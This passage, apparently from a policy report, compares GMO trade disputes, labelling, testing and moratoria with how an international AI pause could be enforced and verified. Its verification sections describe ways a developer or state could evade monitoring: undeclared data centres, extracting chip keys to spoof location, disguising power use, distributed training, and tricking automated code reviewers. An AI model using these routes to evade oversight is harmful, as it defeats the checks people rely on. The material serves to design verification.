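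The national bans were harder to remove. In December 2006 the Commission proposed ordering Austria to lift its bans on two kinds of maize, and only four of the 25 member states supported it. The complainants extended the compliance deadline, and Canada and Argentina later settled in return for regular talks on biotechnology, but the United States did not. The European Union was still filing status reports on the case fifteen years after the ruling (European Union 2021), and USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* lists it as pending.

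Ministers also still regularly failed to reach a majority for or against a product, so the Commission approved products on its own. It has approved dozens of modified crops for food and feed this way. It has approved only one new crop for cultivation since 1998, a starch potato in 2010, which its maker stopped selling in Europe two years later.

In 2015 the Union gave member states the right to opt out of growing an approved crop. A government can ask the applicant to leave its territory out of the approval, or restrict the crop itself for reasons such as land-use planning, farm policy or economic effects. These reasons must not conflict with the Union's assessment of the environmental risk. Seventeen member states opted out for their whole territory that year, as did parts of Belgium and the United Kingdom. Member states cannot use the opt-out to ban imports of approved food and feed. The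 Commission proposed a similar right for those products, but the European Parliament rejected it.

The list of permitted reasons looks like a response to the trade case, whether or not its drafters intended it as one. The 2006 panel held that a law with two purposes can count as two measures. The part that protects health or plants needs scientific support under the SPS Agreement, while a part with another purpose falls under other trade rules. For example, a government that bans a crop to preserve small farms does not have to prove a toxic effect. A moral or economic objection can therefore be easier to defend than a safety concern, even though the rules are meant to keep trade restrictions rational.

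### Mexico's maize

In February 2023, Mexico issued a decree banning genetically modified maize in tortillas and dough. The decree also instructed agencies to phase out the maize in other food and in animal feed, but set no deadline. The government cited the need to protect health, native maize and the rights of indigenous peoples. The United States challenged the decree under the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which has a chapter on health and plant-protection measures. On 20 December 2024, a panel ruled for the United States on all seven claims.

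Mexico had chosen a target of zero risk because its people eat far more maize than most populations do. The panel accepted that a country may choose that target but held that it still needs a suitable risk assessment. Mexico had submitted a database of studies, but the panel objected that nobody had analysed them, identified the experts responsible, or estimated people's exposure to each hazard. Mexico also had not addressed its own earlier assessments, under which it had approved modified maize. Austria's bans had failed for similar reasons.

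The panel was stricter about the phase-out. Mexico argued that it had not yet applied that part of the decree, and its maize imports from the United States reached record levels in 2023 and 2024. The panel held that the plan was already open to challenge because the signal it sent to the market might affect trade. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, which had supported Mexico in the case, calls that definition of trade effects too broad. The criticism is fair, since a government should be able to announce what it is studying. But seed companies decide years ahead what to develop, and a credible threat of a ban can reduce their sales before the ban begins.

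Mexico's economy ministry disagreed with the ruling but promised to respect it, according to Opportimes. On 6 February 2025 the government declared both measures ineffective (USTR's *United States Welcomes Mexico's Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*, 2025). Mexico News Daily reported that President Claudia Sheinbaum had meanwhile said Congress would ban the planting of modified maize, and in March Congress wrote such a ban into the constitution. A planting ban protects native maize more directly than a rule on tortillas. It closes a market for American seed but does not affect the grain trade, which was worth $5.6 billion to American exporters in 2024.

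Mexico complied within seven weeks, while the European Union was still reporting on its own case after fifteen years. Mexico's dependence on trade with the United States explains the difference, not the strength of the legal arguments. Mexico sends about four fifths of its exports there and had a renegotiation of the USMCA ahead of it. A middle power considering an AI restriction should therefore ask how much it sells to the country that would complain, as well as whether it would win the case.

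### Which trade rules could reach a ban on foreign AI

Trade law would barely affect a pause that the United States or China imposed on its own developers' training, but it matters to countries that want to restrict foreign models. The SPS Agreement would probably not apply to such restrictions, since it covers pests, diseases and contaminants in food and feed. A government would then not face the specific duty that Austria and Mexico failed to meet, but other agreements have their own requirements.

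Most people use frontier models over the internet, which makes them a service. The WTO's services agreement requires equal access and equal treatment only in sectors that a country has committed to open, and many countries made that commitment for computer services in the 1990s. Whether those commitments cover modern AI models is unsettled, but WTO tribunals have applied old commitments to new ways of delivering a service. In a case brought by Antigua and Barbuda, the Appellate Body ruled against the American ban on online gambling in 2005. It treated a complete ban on remote supply as a quota of zero, which the United States had committed not to impose.

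The United States nearly won that case with a general exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or public order. The defence failed because American law appeared to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A country importing AI could invoke the same exception, or the one for human life and health. It would have to show a genuine and serious threat, and its defence would probably fail if its own developers could sell what foreign ones could not. In open sectors that require a licence, the services agreement also obliges authorities to answer a complete application "within a reasonable period of time", so something like the rule on undue delay would apply to AI licensing.

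The WTO agreement on technical standards covers goods, including a robot or a phone with a model inside. Standards must not restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security, and officials must carry out required tests as quickly as possible. WTO members have never settled whether a downloaded model is a good or a service.

Newer trade agreements have chapters on digital trade. Under the USMCA, a government may not treat a digital product worse because it comes from another member, or demand a program's source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of sale. A regulator may still require access for a specific investigation, inspection or examination. A pause that ends only after outside evaluators have studied a model's internals would depend on that exception. Lawyers could argue over whether a routine review of every model is specific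 enough, and whether a model's weights, the numbers set during training, count as source code.

In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. No government complained to the WTO, perhaps because the order was short-lived and had clear conditions. A long halt affecting several large companies would be more likely to lead to a trade dispute.

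### How far the security exceptions go

Trade agreements let a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in matters of nuclear material or military supplies, and during war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States has long argued that no tribunal may question such a decision, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel held that it could check whether one of these circumstances existed. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly qualified.

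The panel described an emergency as open or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A worrying test result for a model would probably not qualify, but a major cross-border cyberattack might. The exception is therefore a poor fit for a precautionary pause, which is meant to come before an emergency. The USMCA's security clause does not list the circumstances in which it applies, so it would give a country more freedom.

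A ruling may also have little effect. In 2022 panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium were a response to an emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had lacked the quorum to hear cases since December 2019, so the rulings had no legal force. Importing countries could appeal in the same way to protect an AI pause, unless they have joined the alternative appeal system that the European Union and others set up.

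Countries that adopt a pause would still face pressure outside the WTO. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A well-drafted pause would make it easier for other governments to support the country that adopted it, but it would not remove that threat.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the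 final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

The commerce ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse. The draft serves that aim only partly, because a criminal abroad could use a dangerous model through its interface without having a copy. Still, keeping the model on its developer's servers lets the developer monitor use and cut off a customer, which is impossible once someone else has the weights. The draft would do more to keep Chinese know-how in China than to prevent misuse.

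WTO rules restrict both import and export bans on goods. China lost cases over its export limits on raw materials in 2012 and rare earths in 2014, partly because the limits favoured its own industry over foreign buyers. A complainant could make a similar argument against a safety rule that applies only to exports. But it would first have to persuade a WTO panel that an AI model counts as a good, and China could invoke national security, as the United States does for its controls on advanced chips. China complained to the WTO about those chip controls in December 2022, and they stayed in force.

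The Cartagena Protocol also gives exporters duties, but it leaves the decision to the importing state. The Chinese draft would give that decision to the exporting state, which could protect importing states that have no AI regulator, provided Beijing's reasons for refusing a licence matched their interests.

### A pause on importing powerful models, drafted twice

Suppose a country has one small AI company and buys its frontier models from abroad. Its licensing law requires an answer within 90 days.

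In the bad version of an AI moratorium, a minister tells parliament that the regulator will license no foreign model scoring above 150 on a general capability index "until the public can trust AI". Nobody amends the law, and a domestic company's model that scores 152 stays on sale. Two foreign developers apply, and the regulator sends them new questions every three months, even though the country's own safety institute has tested one of their models and found the risk acceptable.

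In a well-designed moratorium, parliament passes a law covering any model, foreign or domestic, that can break into many well-protected computer systems without human guidance. The regulator publishes an assessment of how attackers could use such a model against the country's hospitals and power grid, how likely that is, and what remains unknown. It decides each application within 30 days and gives reasons. A refusal expires after six months unless the regulator renews it based on new tests.

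The table applies the 2006 panel's tests to both versions by analogy, because the SPS Agreement would probably not cover either version. The row on equal treatment draws on the gambling case.

| Test | Bad version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a halt that others can challenge? | Yes, from the minister's statement and the unanswered applications | Yes, the published law |
| Is the delay undue? | Yes; waiting for public trust does not test the model against any existing requirement | No; each applicant gets a prompt decision |
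| Does a risk assessment support the halt? | No; the country's own institute found the risk acceptable | Probably, if it estimates likelihood as well as naming the danger |
| Is a provisional halt justified by missing evidence? | No; nobody has identified a gap or begun to fill it | Yes, if the gap is real and the tests are under way |
| Does it treat foreign and domestic models equally? | No | Yes |
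| Would an international AI treaty help? | Perhaps not, if the complaining country had not joined | The same |

Even a well-designed moratorium could fail the necessity test. A foreign developer's government would probably propose a milder measure, such as licensing the model only to vetted security companies. The regulator would then need evidence that people could get around those limits, and its own assessment should already contain that evidence.

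A harder objection is that the pause might achieve little. WTO tribunals consider how much a measure contributes to its aim, and an attacker in another country could still use the model against the same hospitals. The regulator could answer that the pause keeps the model out of the hospitals' own systems, where a misbehaving agent would start with access that an outside attacker lacks. But that argument supports a ban on running such models inside critical services better than a ban on all imports, so the government would have a stronger case if it limited the pause to that use.

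## Checking that a pause is kept

Even a pause that would survive a trade dispute achieves little if nobody can tell whether developers are complying. Biosafety authorities check compliance with GMO rules by reading shipping documents and testing samples of the goods. Campaigners and a foreign customer, not government inspectors, discovered two of the most expensive failures so far. The campaigners paid a laboratory to test taco shells, and the customer tested a delivery of rice.

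### What Article 18 puts on paper

Article 18 of the Cartagena Protocol requires documents to accompany shipments of living modified organisms (LMOs). The amount of detail required depends on how the importer will use the organisms.

| Shipment | What the documents must state |
|---|---|
| Seed and other LMOs for release | That these are LMOs, which ones, and their relevant traits; handling rules; importer and exporter; a declaration that the shipment complies with the Protocol |
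| LMOs for laboratories and other contained use | That these are LMOs; handling rules; the recipient |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | That the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not meant for release; a contact for questions |

The least informative documents therefore accompany grain, which makes up nearly all the trade by weight. On 27 January 2000, two days before the Protocol's adoption, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments had almost agreed on the concepts in this article but still had to discuss how to identify the organisms. They were able to finish without settling that question by using the phrase "may contain". They gave themselves two years from the Protocol's entry into force to write detailed rules.

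Under the original wording, an exporter could label every cargo of American maize "may contain LMOs", and the importer learned nothing new. The Parties missed their deadline in 2005, when Brazil and New Zealand blocked a stricter text. They reached a compromise at Curitiba, Brazil, in March 2006. An exporter that knows which LMOs are in a cargo, because it has kept its harvests apart, must now state that the cargo "contains" them. One that does not know can still write "may contain", but has to list the LMOs that might be present.

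This spares bulk traders the cost of separate silos, but it also lets an exporter declare less by not finding out what it is shipping. A later review left both wordings in place. Mexico, the United States and Canada had already agreed in 2003 that grain sold as unmodified would not need the warning if it was at least 95 per cent unmodified.

The lists are useful because each modification has a unique identifier, a nine-character code in a format designed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. MON 810, the maize that Austria banned, is MON-ØØ81Ø-6. MON stands for Monsanto, the next five characters identify the modification, and the last digit helps to catch copying errors. A customs officer can look up the code in the Biosafety Clearing-House and find the risk assessments. But the officer is relying on what the exporter wrote, and needs a laboratory test to check it.

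### Laboratory tests and their limits

Laboratories mostly use the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure. To screen for modified crops, they look for pieces of DNA that many of these crops share, such as the viral sequence that Quist and Chapela searched for in Oaxaca. To identify a particular crop, they look for the junction between the inserted DNA and the plant's own, which is different for each modification.

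The laboratory needs to know that sequence. To measure how much is present, it also needs reference material, meaning samples with a known modified content. Both normally come from the developer. EU law requires anyone applying for approval to hand over a detection method and samples. A developer that never applies has no such duty, so official laboratories may have no specific test if its experimental crop escapes.

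Most labelling laws allow for accidental traces of approved genetically modified crops. The EU requires a label once more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient is modified. The limit is 1 per cent in Australia and New Zealand, 3 per cent in South Korea, and 5 per cent in Japan and the United States. For unapproved crops, the limit is usually zero or the lowest level a laboratory can detect.

PCR can detect the change in some gene-edited crops but can't show what caused it. If a breeder edits one letter of a plant's DNA, a laboratory that knows where to look can find the new letter, but radiation or chance could have produced the same one. The European Network of GMO Laboratories concluded in 2019 that it could not offer a test that proves editing in such plants.

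In 2020, researchers backed by Greenpeace and other groups published a test for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape from the American company Cibus. The test reliably detected the altered DNA letter. Official laboratories replied that it could not show that gene editing had caused the change, and Cibus maintained that the mutation had arisen by chance in cell culture. Inspectors may have to rely on breeders' records to identify edited plants, whatever legal status their country gives them.

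### StarLink maize and LL601 rice

StarLink was an insect-resistant maize from the company Aventis. American regulators approved it in 1998 for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food, because its insecticidal protein broke down slowly in digestion tests and might have caused allergies. Farmers and grain stores therefore had to keep it apart from maize that looked the same. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells sold by Kraft.

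Farmers had planted StarLink on only about 0.4 per cent of American maize land, yet food companies recalled more than 300 products. Colin Carter and Aaron Smith (2007) estimated in *Estimating the Market Effect of a Food Scare* that the episode lowered American maize prices by 6.8 per cent for at least a year. Farmers who had never grown StarLink bore most of that loss, and a group of them later obtained a $110 million settlement. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people who reported allergic reactions and found no evidence that the protein in StarLink had caused them.

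LL601 was a herbicide-tolerant rice that nobody had permission to sell. Aventis ended its field trials in 2001, and Bayer bought the business the following year. In January 2006 a foreign customer of Riceland Foods, a farmers' cooperative in Arkansas, found modified DNA in its rice. Riceland's own tests that spring found it in rice from several states. Bayer identified it as LL601 and told the government on 31 July, and the public learned of it on 18 August. The contamination came to about six grains in 10,000.

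Japan stopped importing American long-grain rice, and the European Union demanded test certificates. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to about 11,000 farmers. Federal investigators had spent more than 8,500 hours on the case without establishing how LL601 got into commercial seed. The Department of Agriculture took no enforcement action, and in November 2006 it approved LL601 for cultivation, which made further planting legal.

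Both cases count in favour of testable products, because people with no official powers could expose a violation. But LL601 was discovered about five years after the trials ended, and by then the rice had spread through the supply of a popular variety. The heavy costs came from buyers and civil courts, and a company would have had little to fear from regulators alone.

### The compliance committee and the liability protocol

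The Protocol's bodies dealt with neither case because the United States is not a Party. Parties mainly report on themselves, in national reports due about every four years. Many submit them late, and nobody audits the answers.

A compliance committee of fifteen people, three from each United Nations region, follows up on what is missing. A Party can bring its own difficulties to the committee or complain about another Party whose conduct affects it, though governments have rarely used the second option. The committee gives advice, recommends help and asks for action plans. The Parties together can issue a caution or publish a breach, but they have no agreed power to fine a Party or suspend its trade.

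Offering help rather than fines suits the breaches the committee usually sees, such as those by a government that has no biosafety law or only one official to apply it. A fine would leave such a government with even less money for inspectors. The same approach would be nearly useless against a state that secretly trained a prohibited AI model, because the state would be breaking the agreement on purpose and would not want help to stop.

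The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a 2010 liability treaty, is somewhat tougher. If a living modified organism causes damage, a national authority can order the operator (whoever controls the organism) to contain and repair the damage, or do the work itself and charge the operator. The damage must be a measurable and significant harm to biodiversity, taking account of risks to human health, and the authority must show that the organism caused it.

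The treaty entered into force in March 2018, but only about a third of the Protocol's Parties have joined, and no government has used it in a prominent case. Proving causation is hard when a wild plant may be declining for several reasons. The treaty's definition of damage would also have excluded lost sales, which were the main losses from StarLink and LL601. A liability rule for AI would need a wider definition, since cyberattacks mostly cause financial losses and interrupt services.

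### Sampling seeds and sampling data centres

Suppose a share p of the seeds in a cargo is modified and a laboratory tests n seeds drawn at random. Each seed has a probability of 1 − p of being unmodified, so all n are unmodified with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one modified seed is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a rate of 0.1 per cent, 3,000 seeds are enough for 95 per cent confidence:

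1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.95

A sample of 3,000 maize kernels weighs about a kilogram and is enough to test either a lorry or a 50,000-tonne ship, as long as inspectors take kernels from all over the cargo. The genetically modified rice LL601 was present at only about 0.06 per cent, so a sample of 3,000 grains would have had about an 83 per cent chance of including it. A laboratory would have needed about 5,000 grains for a 95 per cent chance.

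If a country has 200 data centres and one of them is conducting a prohibited training run, inspectors who visit ten at random have a 5 per cent chance (10/200) of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to visit 190. The violation is more common here, at one in 200, than in the seed example, but visiting a data centre costs far more than testing a kernel, so inspectors cannot make up for the low rate with a huge sample.

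If inspectors visit a new random sample of ten sites every month, their chance of finding the site within a year is only 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent, and that assumes the operator keeps the work in the same place. A clean result is also less useful to inspectors of an AI pause than to an importer testing for modified kernels. The importer can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.1 per cent and accept whatever remains, but the inspectors are looking for a single violation.

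All of this assumes that the site breaking the pause is on the list of declared data centres, since random visits to those will never find an undeclared one. Inspectors do much better with a lead. If a tip narrows the search to 20 sites, ten visits have a 50 per cent chance of finding the right one.

### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how two rival states, such as the United States and China, could check an agreement when either might use government resources to cheat. They would track advanced AI chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make these chips, so inspectors can start counting at the factory, whereas a data centre may look like many other industrial buildings.

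Inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, they could use chips whose location can be checked remotely. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using more servers can narrow down the location.

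The remote method reveals less about a data centre and needs no foreign visitors, but an owner who extracted the key could have another device answer from the permitted location. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem. Neither method works if smugglers can divert chips before anyone records them.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell a prohibited training run from permitted work, such as running existing models for customers. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres record every job and that inspectors check the records. The operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a violation.

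How strictly an operator must account for its chips' time depends on the size of the data centre. If a chip does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 operations, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, takes about 556,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so the run would use less than 8 per cent of them. At a site with 100,000 chips it would use less than 1 per cent, so the operator would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the month's chip-hours to rule out such a run.

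Inspectors could check the records in several ways:

- They could repeat a sample of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. No such place exists, and Scher and Thiergart call it "a tall order".
- They could infer the type of work from outside signs such as power use. A determined cheat could disguise these.
- They could limit the data that flows between groups of chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange large corrections to the model constantly, while an answer to a customer is only a little text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow external one could serve customers but could not usefully join a large training run.
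- They could attach a secure processor to each chip to compare what is in its memory with the declared job. One version might take less than two years to design and test, and technicians could then fit it to existing chips.

The limit on data flow looks like the best of these for an early agreement, because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. But Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, could let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips carry out a prohibited run together. Inspectors might then have to watch fairly small data centres too. More efficient algorithms would make prohibited runs smaller and so easier to hide.

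A pause based on capability tests also requires proof that the tested model is the one in use. A protected area of a chip could run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. It could also confirm that the tested and deployed models have the same weights. However, current chips may not withstand a government's attempts to break in. Proof that evaluators have the right model also doesn't make their tests better at revealing what it can do.

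Scher and Thiergart think verification of many agreements is feasible at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. But they add that most of their methods first need years of research. Two years later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still listed chip-use verification among the methods needing substantial work.

### Checking that research has stopped

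Research is harder to check because it can take so little compute. Scher cites an estimate that about half the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips, or around 10^21 operations, to develop. The draft treaty leaves training unrestricted below ten times that many operations. Scher describes clusters of this size as "effectively undetectable".

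A covert laboratory would still eventually need a large cluster to test its ideas, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If inspectors review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, the laboratory cannot use a monitored cluster without revealing its work. These reviews would not catch someone with a big enough secret data centre, but they would make small secret data centres much less valuable.

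Scher lists 28 measures, some of which are for prevention rather than checking. Eight target covert projects, twelve target organisations that have declared themselves, five target monitored chips, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and knowledge from spreading. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Few people would need watching, plausibly thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, because few have the skills to advance the frontier.

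Scher prefers automated checks for declared companies. An AI system could read their code and alert inspectors only to suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would then have to make sure that the system had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Full-time auditors are a more familiar option. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978.

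Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right, which makes it a weaker precedent than it looks. Diplomats might be just as reluctant to demand an inspection of a rival's AI laboratory.

Scher's account does not solve the problems of secret data centres and experiments too small to detect. Both get worse as AI systems take over research, because copies of a model in a hidden data centre don't need a large human staff, which leaves fewer people who could expose the project. Scher guesses that banning the research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If AI systems do most of the work, a small fraction of today's human effort could still produce a lot of progress.

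Governments could also misuse searches and monitoring software against political opponents or legitimate science, as Scher acknowledges. Protected channels for whistleblowers carry much less of this risk, which is another reason to start with them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September would check a company's conduct as well as its chip use. He described them as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and wanted them to assess both the finished models and how the company trains them.

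The terms on which evaluators work matter more than their title. On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out the terms they wanted in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should control what they publish, and AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings. They also wanted each company to admit several evaluator organisations and let them disagree openly.

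Anthropic announced its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, the same day. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture would probably fail the signatories' test of independence, because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic and earns money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report, and no settled way to fund their work.

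METR, a nonprofit, is a stronger candidate. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that it was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic cannot veto what the researchers publish. It can redact material in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

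On 5 November METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began in August, before Amodei's commitment. It took 11 weeks and included about 15 interviews with employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

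Readers cannot check most of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one announced in October. The company removed more than half of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a faster way to build AI would defeat the purpose of slowing down. But a government inspector with a legal duty of confidentiality could read the evidence without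 publishing it, as bank supervisors do with a bank's accounts.

Outsiders must rely on METR's account, which is better than having only Anthropic's. METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. During a pause that depended on such a threshold, an outsider should make this kind of dispute public.

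OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could find true or false, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, which would require evaluators to confirm that safeguards are adequate, but it is less serious for a plain halt. Six people with access to a company's systems could reasonably hope to check a claim such as "We have started no training run above 10^24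 operations since 1 March."

### How far the biosafety methods carry over

A modified plant carries its inserted DNA into its seed and often into food, where an outsider can detect it years later. AI training also relies on physical equipment, such as chips and power lines, but a finished model contains no reliable record of how much computing went into it or where. An unexplained jump in ability can raise suspicion, though Scher treats it only as a reason to investigate. Gene-edited crops are a closer comparison to AI models, because inspectors may have to ask for the breeder's records.

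Testing AI systems also requires more sustained cooperation than testing crops. A seed developer provides a test method and samples once, and laboratories can then test its crop for decades without asking again. AI evaluators need continuing access to systems that change every week, and a company that admits them voluntarily can restrict what they see or end their access. A law could require access and treat its loss as a breach in itself.

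The two fields differ most in how much harm a missed violation can do. A stray grain of LL601 did almost no harm on its own, so a tolerance of 0.9 per cent or even 5 per cent can make sense for approved crops. One completed training run could undo an AI pause, because people can copy the resulting model without limit. That is a reason to monitor every large cluster and use random visits only as a supplement. Partial monitoring can still help, because a cheat with only a small hidden cluster could need years to finish a prohibited run, and gaining that time may be the purpose of the pause.

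The harder a violation is to detect, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. If a developer expects to gain $1 billion from a secret training run and has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, a fine must exceed $20 billion to outweigh the gain. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover on developers of general-purpose models, which is better but would still be less than $20 billion for most companies.

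Raising the chance of detection is usually more practical than raising fines that far. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine needed in this example falls to $2 billion. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. At those rates, an employee who reported the run could earn at least $200 million. Such rewards might work well inside a company, but they would do little about a government running the project itself. For that case, Scher suggests asylum for informants and their families.

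## How national GMO moratoria were renewed or ended, and what they cost

Someone has to decide whether to end or renew a pause, even when everyone obeys it. Governments and courts in seven places have halted genetically modified crops since 2001, and only New Zealand's halt ended on the date originally set.

| Place | Legal form and stated reason | Expiry and renewals | Condition for ending | Research commissioned | Status |
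|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Act of Parliament; time to write rules after a public inquiry | October 2003; not renewed | None beyond the date | Royal Commission beforehand, economic study during the halt | Ended in 2003; releases need approval case by case |
| South Australia | State act and regulations; protecting export markets | Renewed in 2008, 2014 and 2017, the last time to 2025 | A guarantee from industry that it could keep crops apart, recommended by a parliamentary committee | Economic review, 2018–2019 | Lifted on the mainland in 2020; indefinite on Kangaroo Island |
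| Switzerland | Constitutional amendment, later ordinary law; GMO-free farming and time for research | 2010; extended five times, now to 2030 | None beyond the date | National research programme, 2005–2012 | In force |
| India (Bt brinjal) | Minister's decision; doubts about long-term safety | None | Independent studies that satisfy the public and scientists | No programme to match the condition | Not lifted |
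| Peru | Act of Congress; protecting native crops | 2021; extended to 2035 | None beyond the date | Surveys of native crops | In force |
| Kenya | Cabinet ban on imports; health | None | Enough evidence that modified food is safe | Expert task force | Cabinet lifted the ban in 2022; an appeal court suspended the lifting in 2025 |
| Philippines (Golden Rice, Bt eggplant) | Court ruling; right to a healthy environment | None | Proof of safety and legal compliance | Left to the developers | Permits revoked in 2024; government appealed |

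Brinjal is the Indian name for eggplant. Bt brinjal, like Bt maize, makes its own insecticide. Golden Rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A.

### New Zealand and South Australia

New Zealand held its inquiry before its moratorium. A Royal Commission received more than 10,000 public submissions and in July 2001 advised the country to keep its options open and proceed carefully. The government then stopped GMO releases for two years while officials wrote a law on conditional release, which lets the regulator approve a crop with controls attached. The Green Party and thousands of protesters wanted an extension. But after the 2002 election the Labour government no longer needed the Greens for its majority, and the moratorium lapsed on 29 October 2003. Twenty years later, farmers were still not growing any modified crops commercially.

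South Australia's moratorium was about markets from the start, because Australia's federal regulators already judge whether a crop is safe. The state wanted time to find out whether genetically modified canola (oilseed rape) would make other farmers lose customers. The 2017 renewal postponed the expiry of the South Australian Government's *Genetically Modified Crops Management Regulations 2008* (2008) to September 2025. The renewal began as a Greens bill and passed the upper house by a single vote, according to *South Australia is GM-free-secure till 2025* (2017), published by the campaign site GMWatch.

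The Liberals won South Australia's election in March 2018 after promising an independent review of the moratorium, and received the review in February 2019. In *Independent Review of the South Australian GM Food Crop Moratorium*, the economist Anderson (2019) found little sign that the ban helped farmers sell their crops. The government planned to lift the ban that December, but Labor, the Greens and the small party SA Best together blocked the plan (Farming Ahead's *GM crop moratorium to continue*). In March 2020 the upper house rejected regulations allowing the crops, and the minister reissued them within a day (Genetic Literacy Project's *Just-lifted South Australia GMO crop ban could be restored* (2020)).

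Under a compromise the parties reached that May, mainland councils had six months to apply to stay GM-free if they believed GM-free crops earned a better price (Genetic Literacy Project, *Farm groups back South Australia plan to allow GMO crop cultivation*, 2020). The government approved none of the applications (Farming Ahead, *GM crop ban lifted in South Australia*). Kangaroo Island kept its ban indefinitely (Barossa Council, *Genetically Modified (GM) Crop moratorium*).

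### Switzerland's five extensions

Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium in November 2005 against the advice of the Federal Council, which had warned that it could drive researchers abroad and lead to trade complaints. The text exempted research, including field trials, so that scientists could study the crops before the five years ended. The government also asked for a national research programme, NRP 59, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*.

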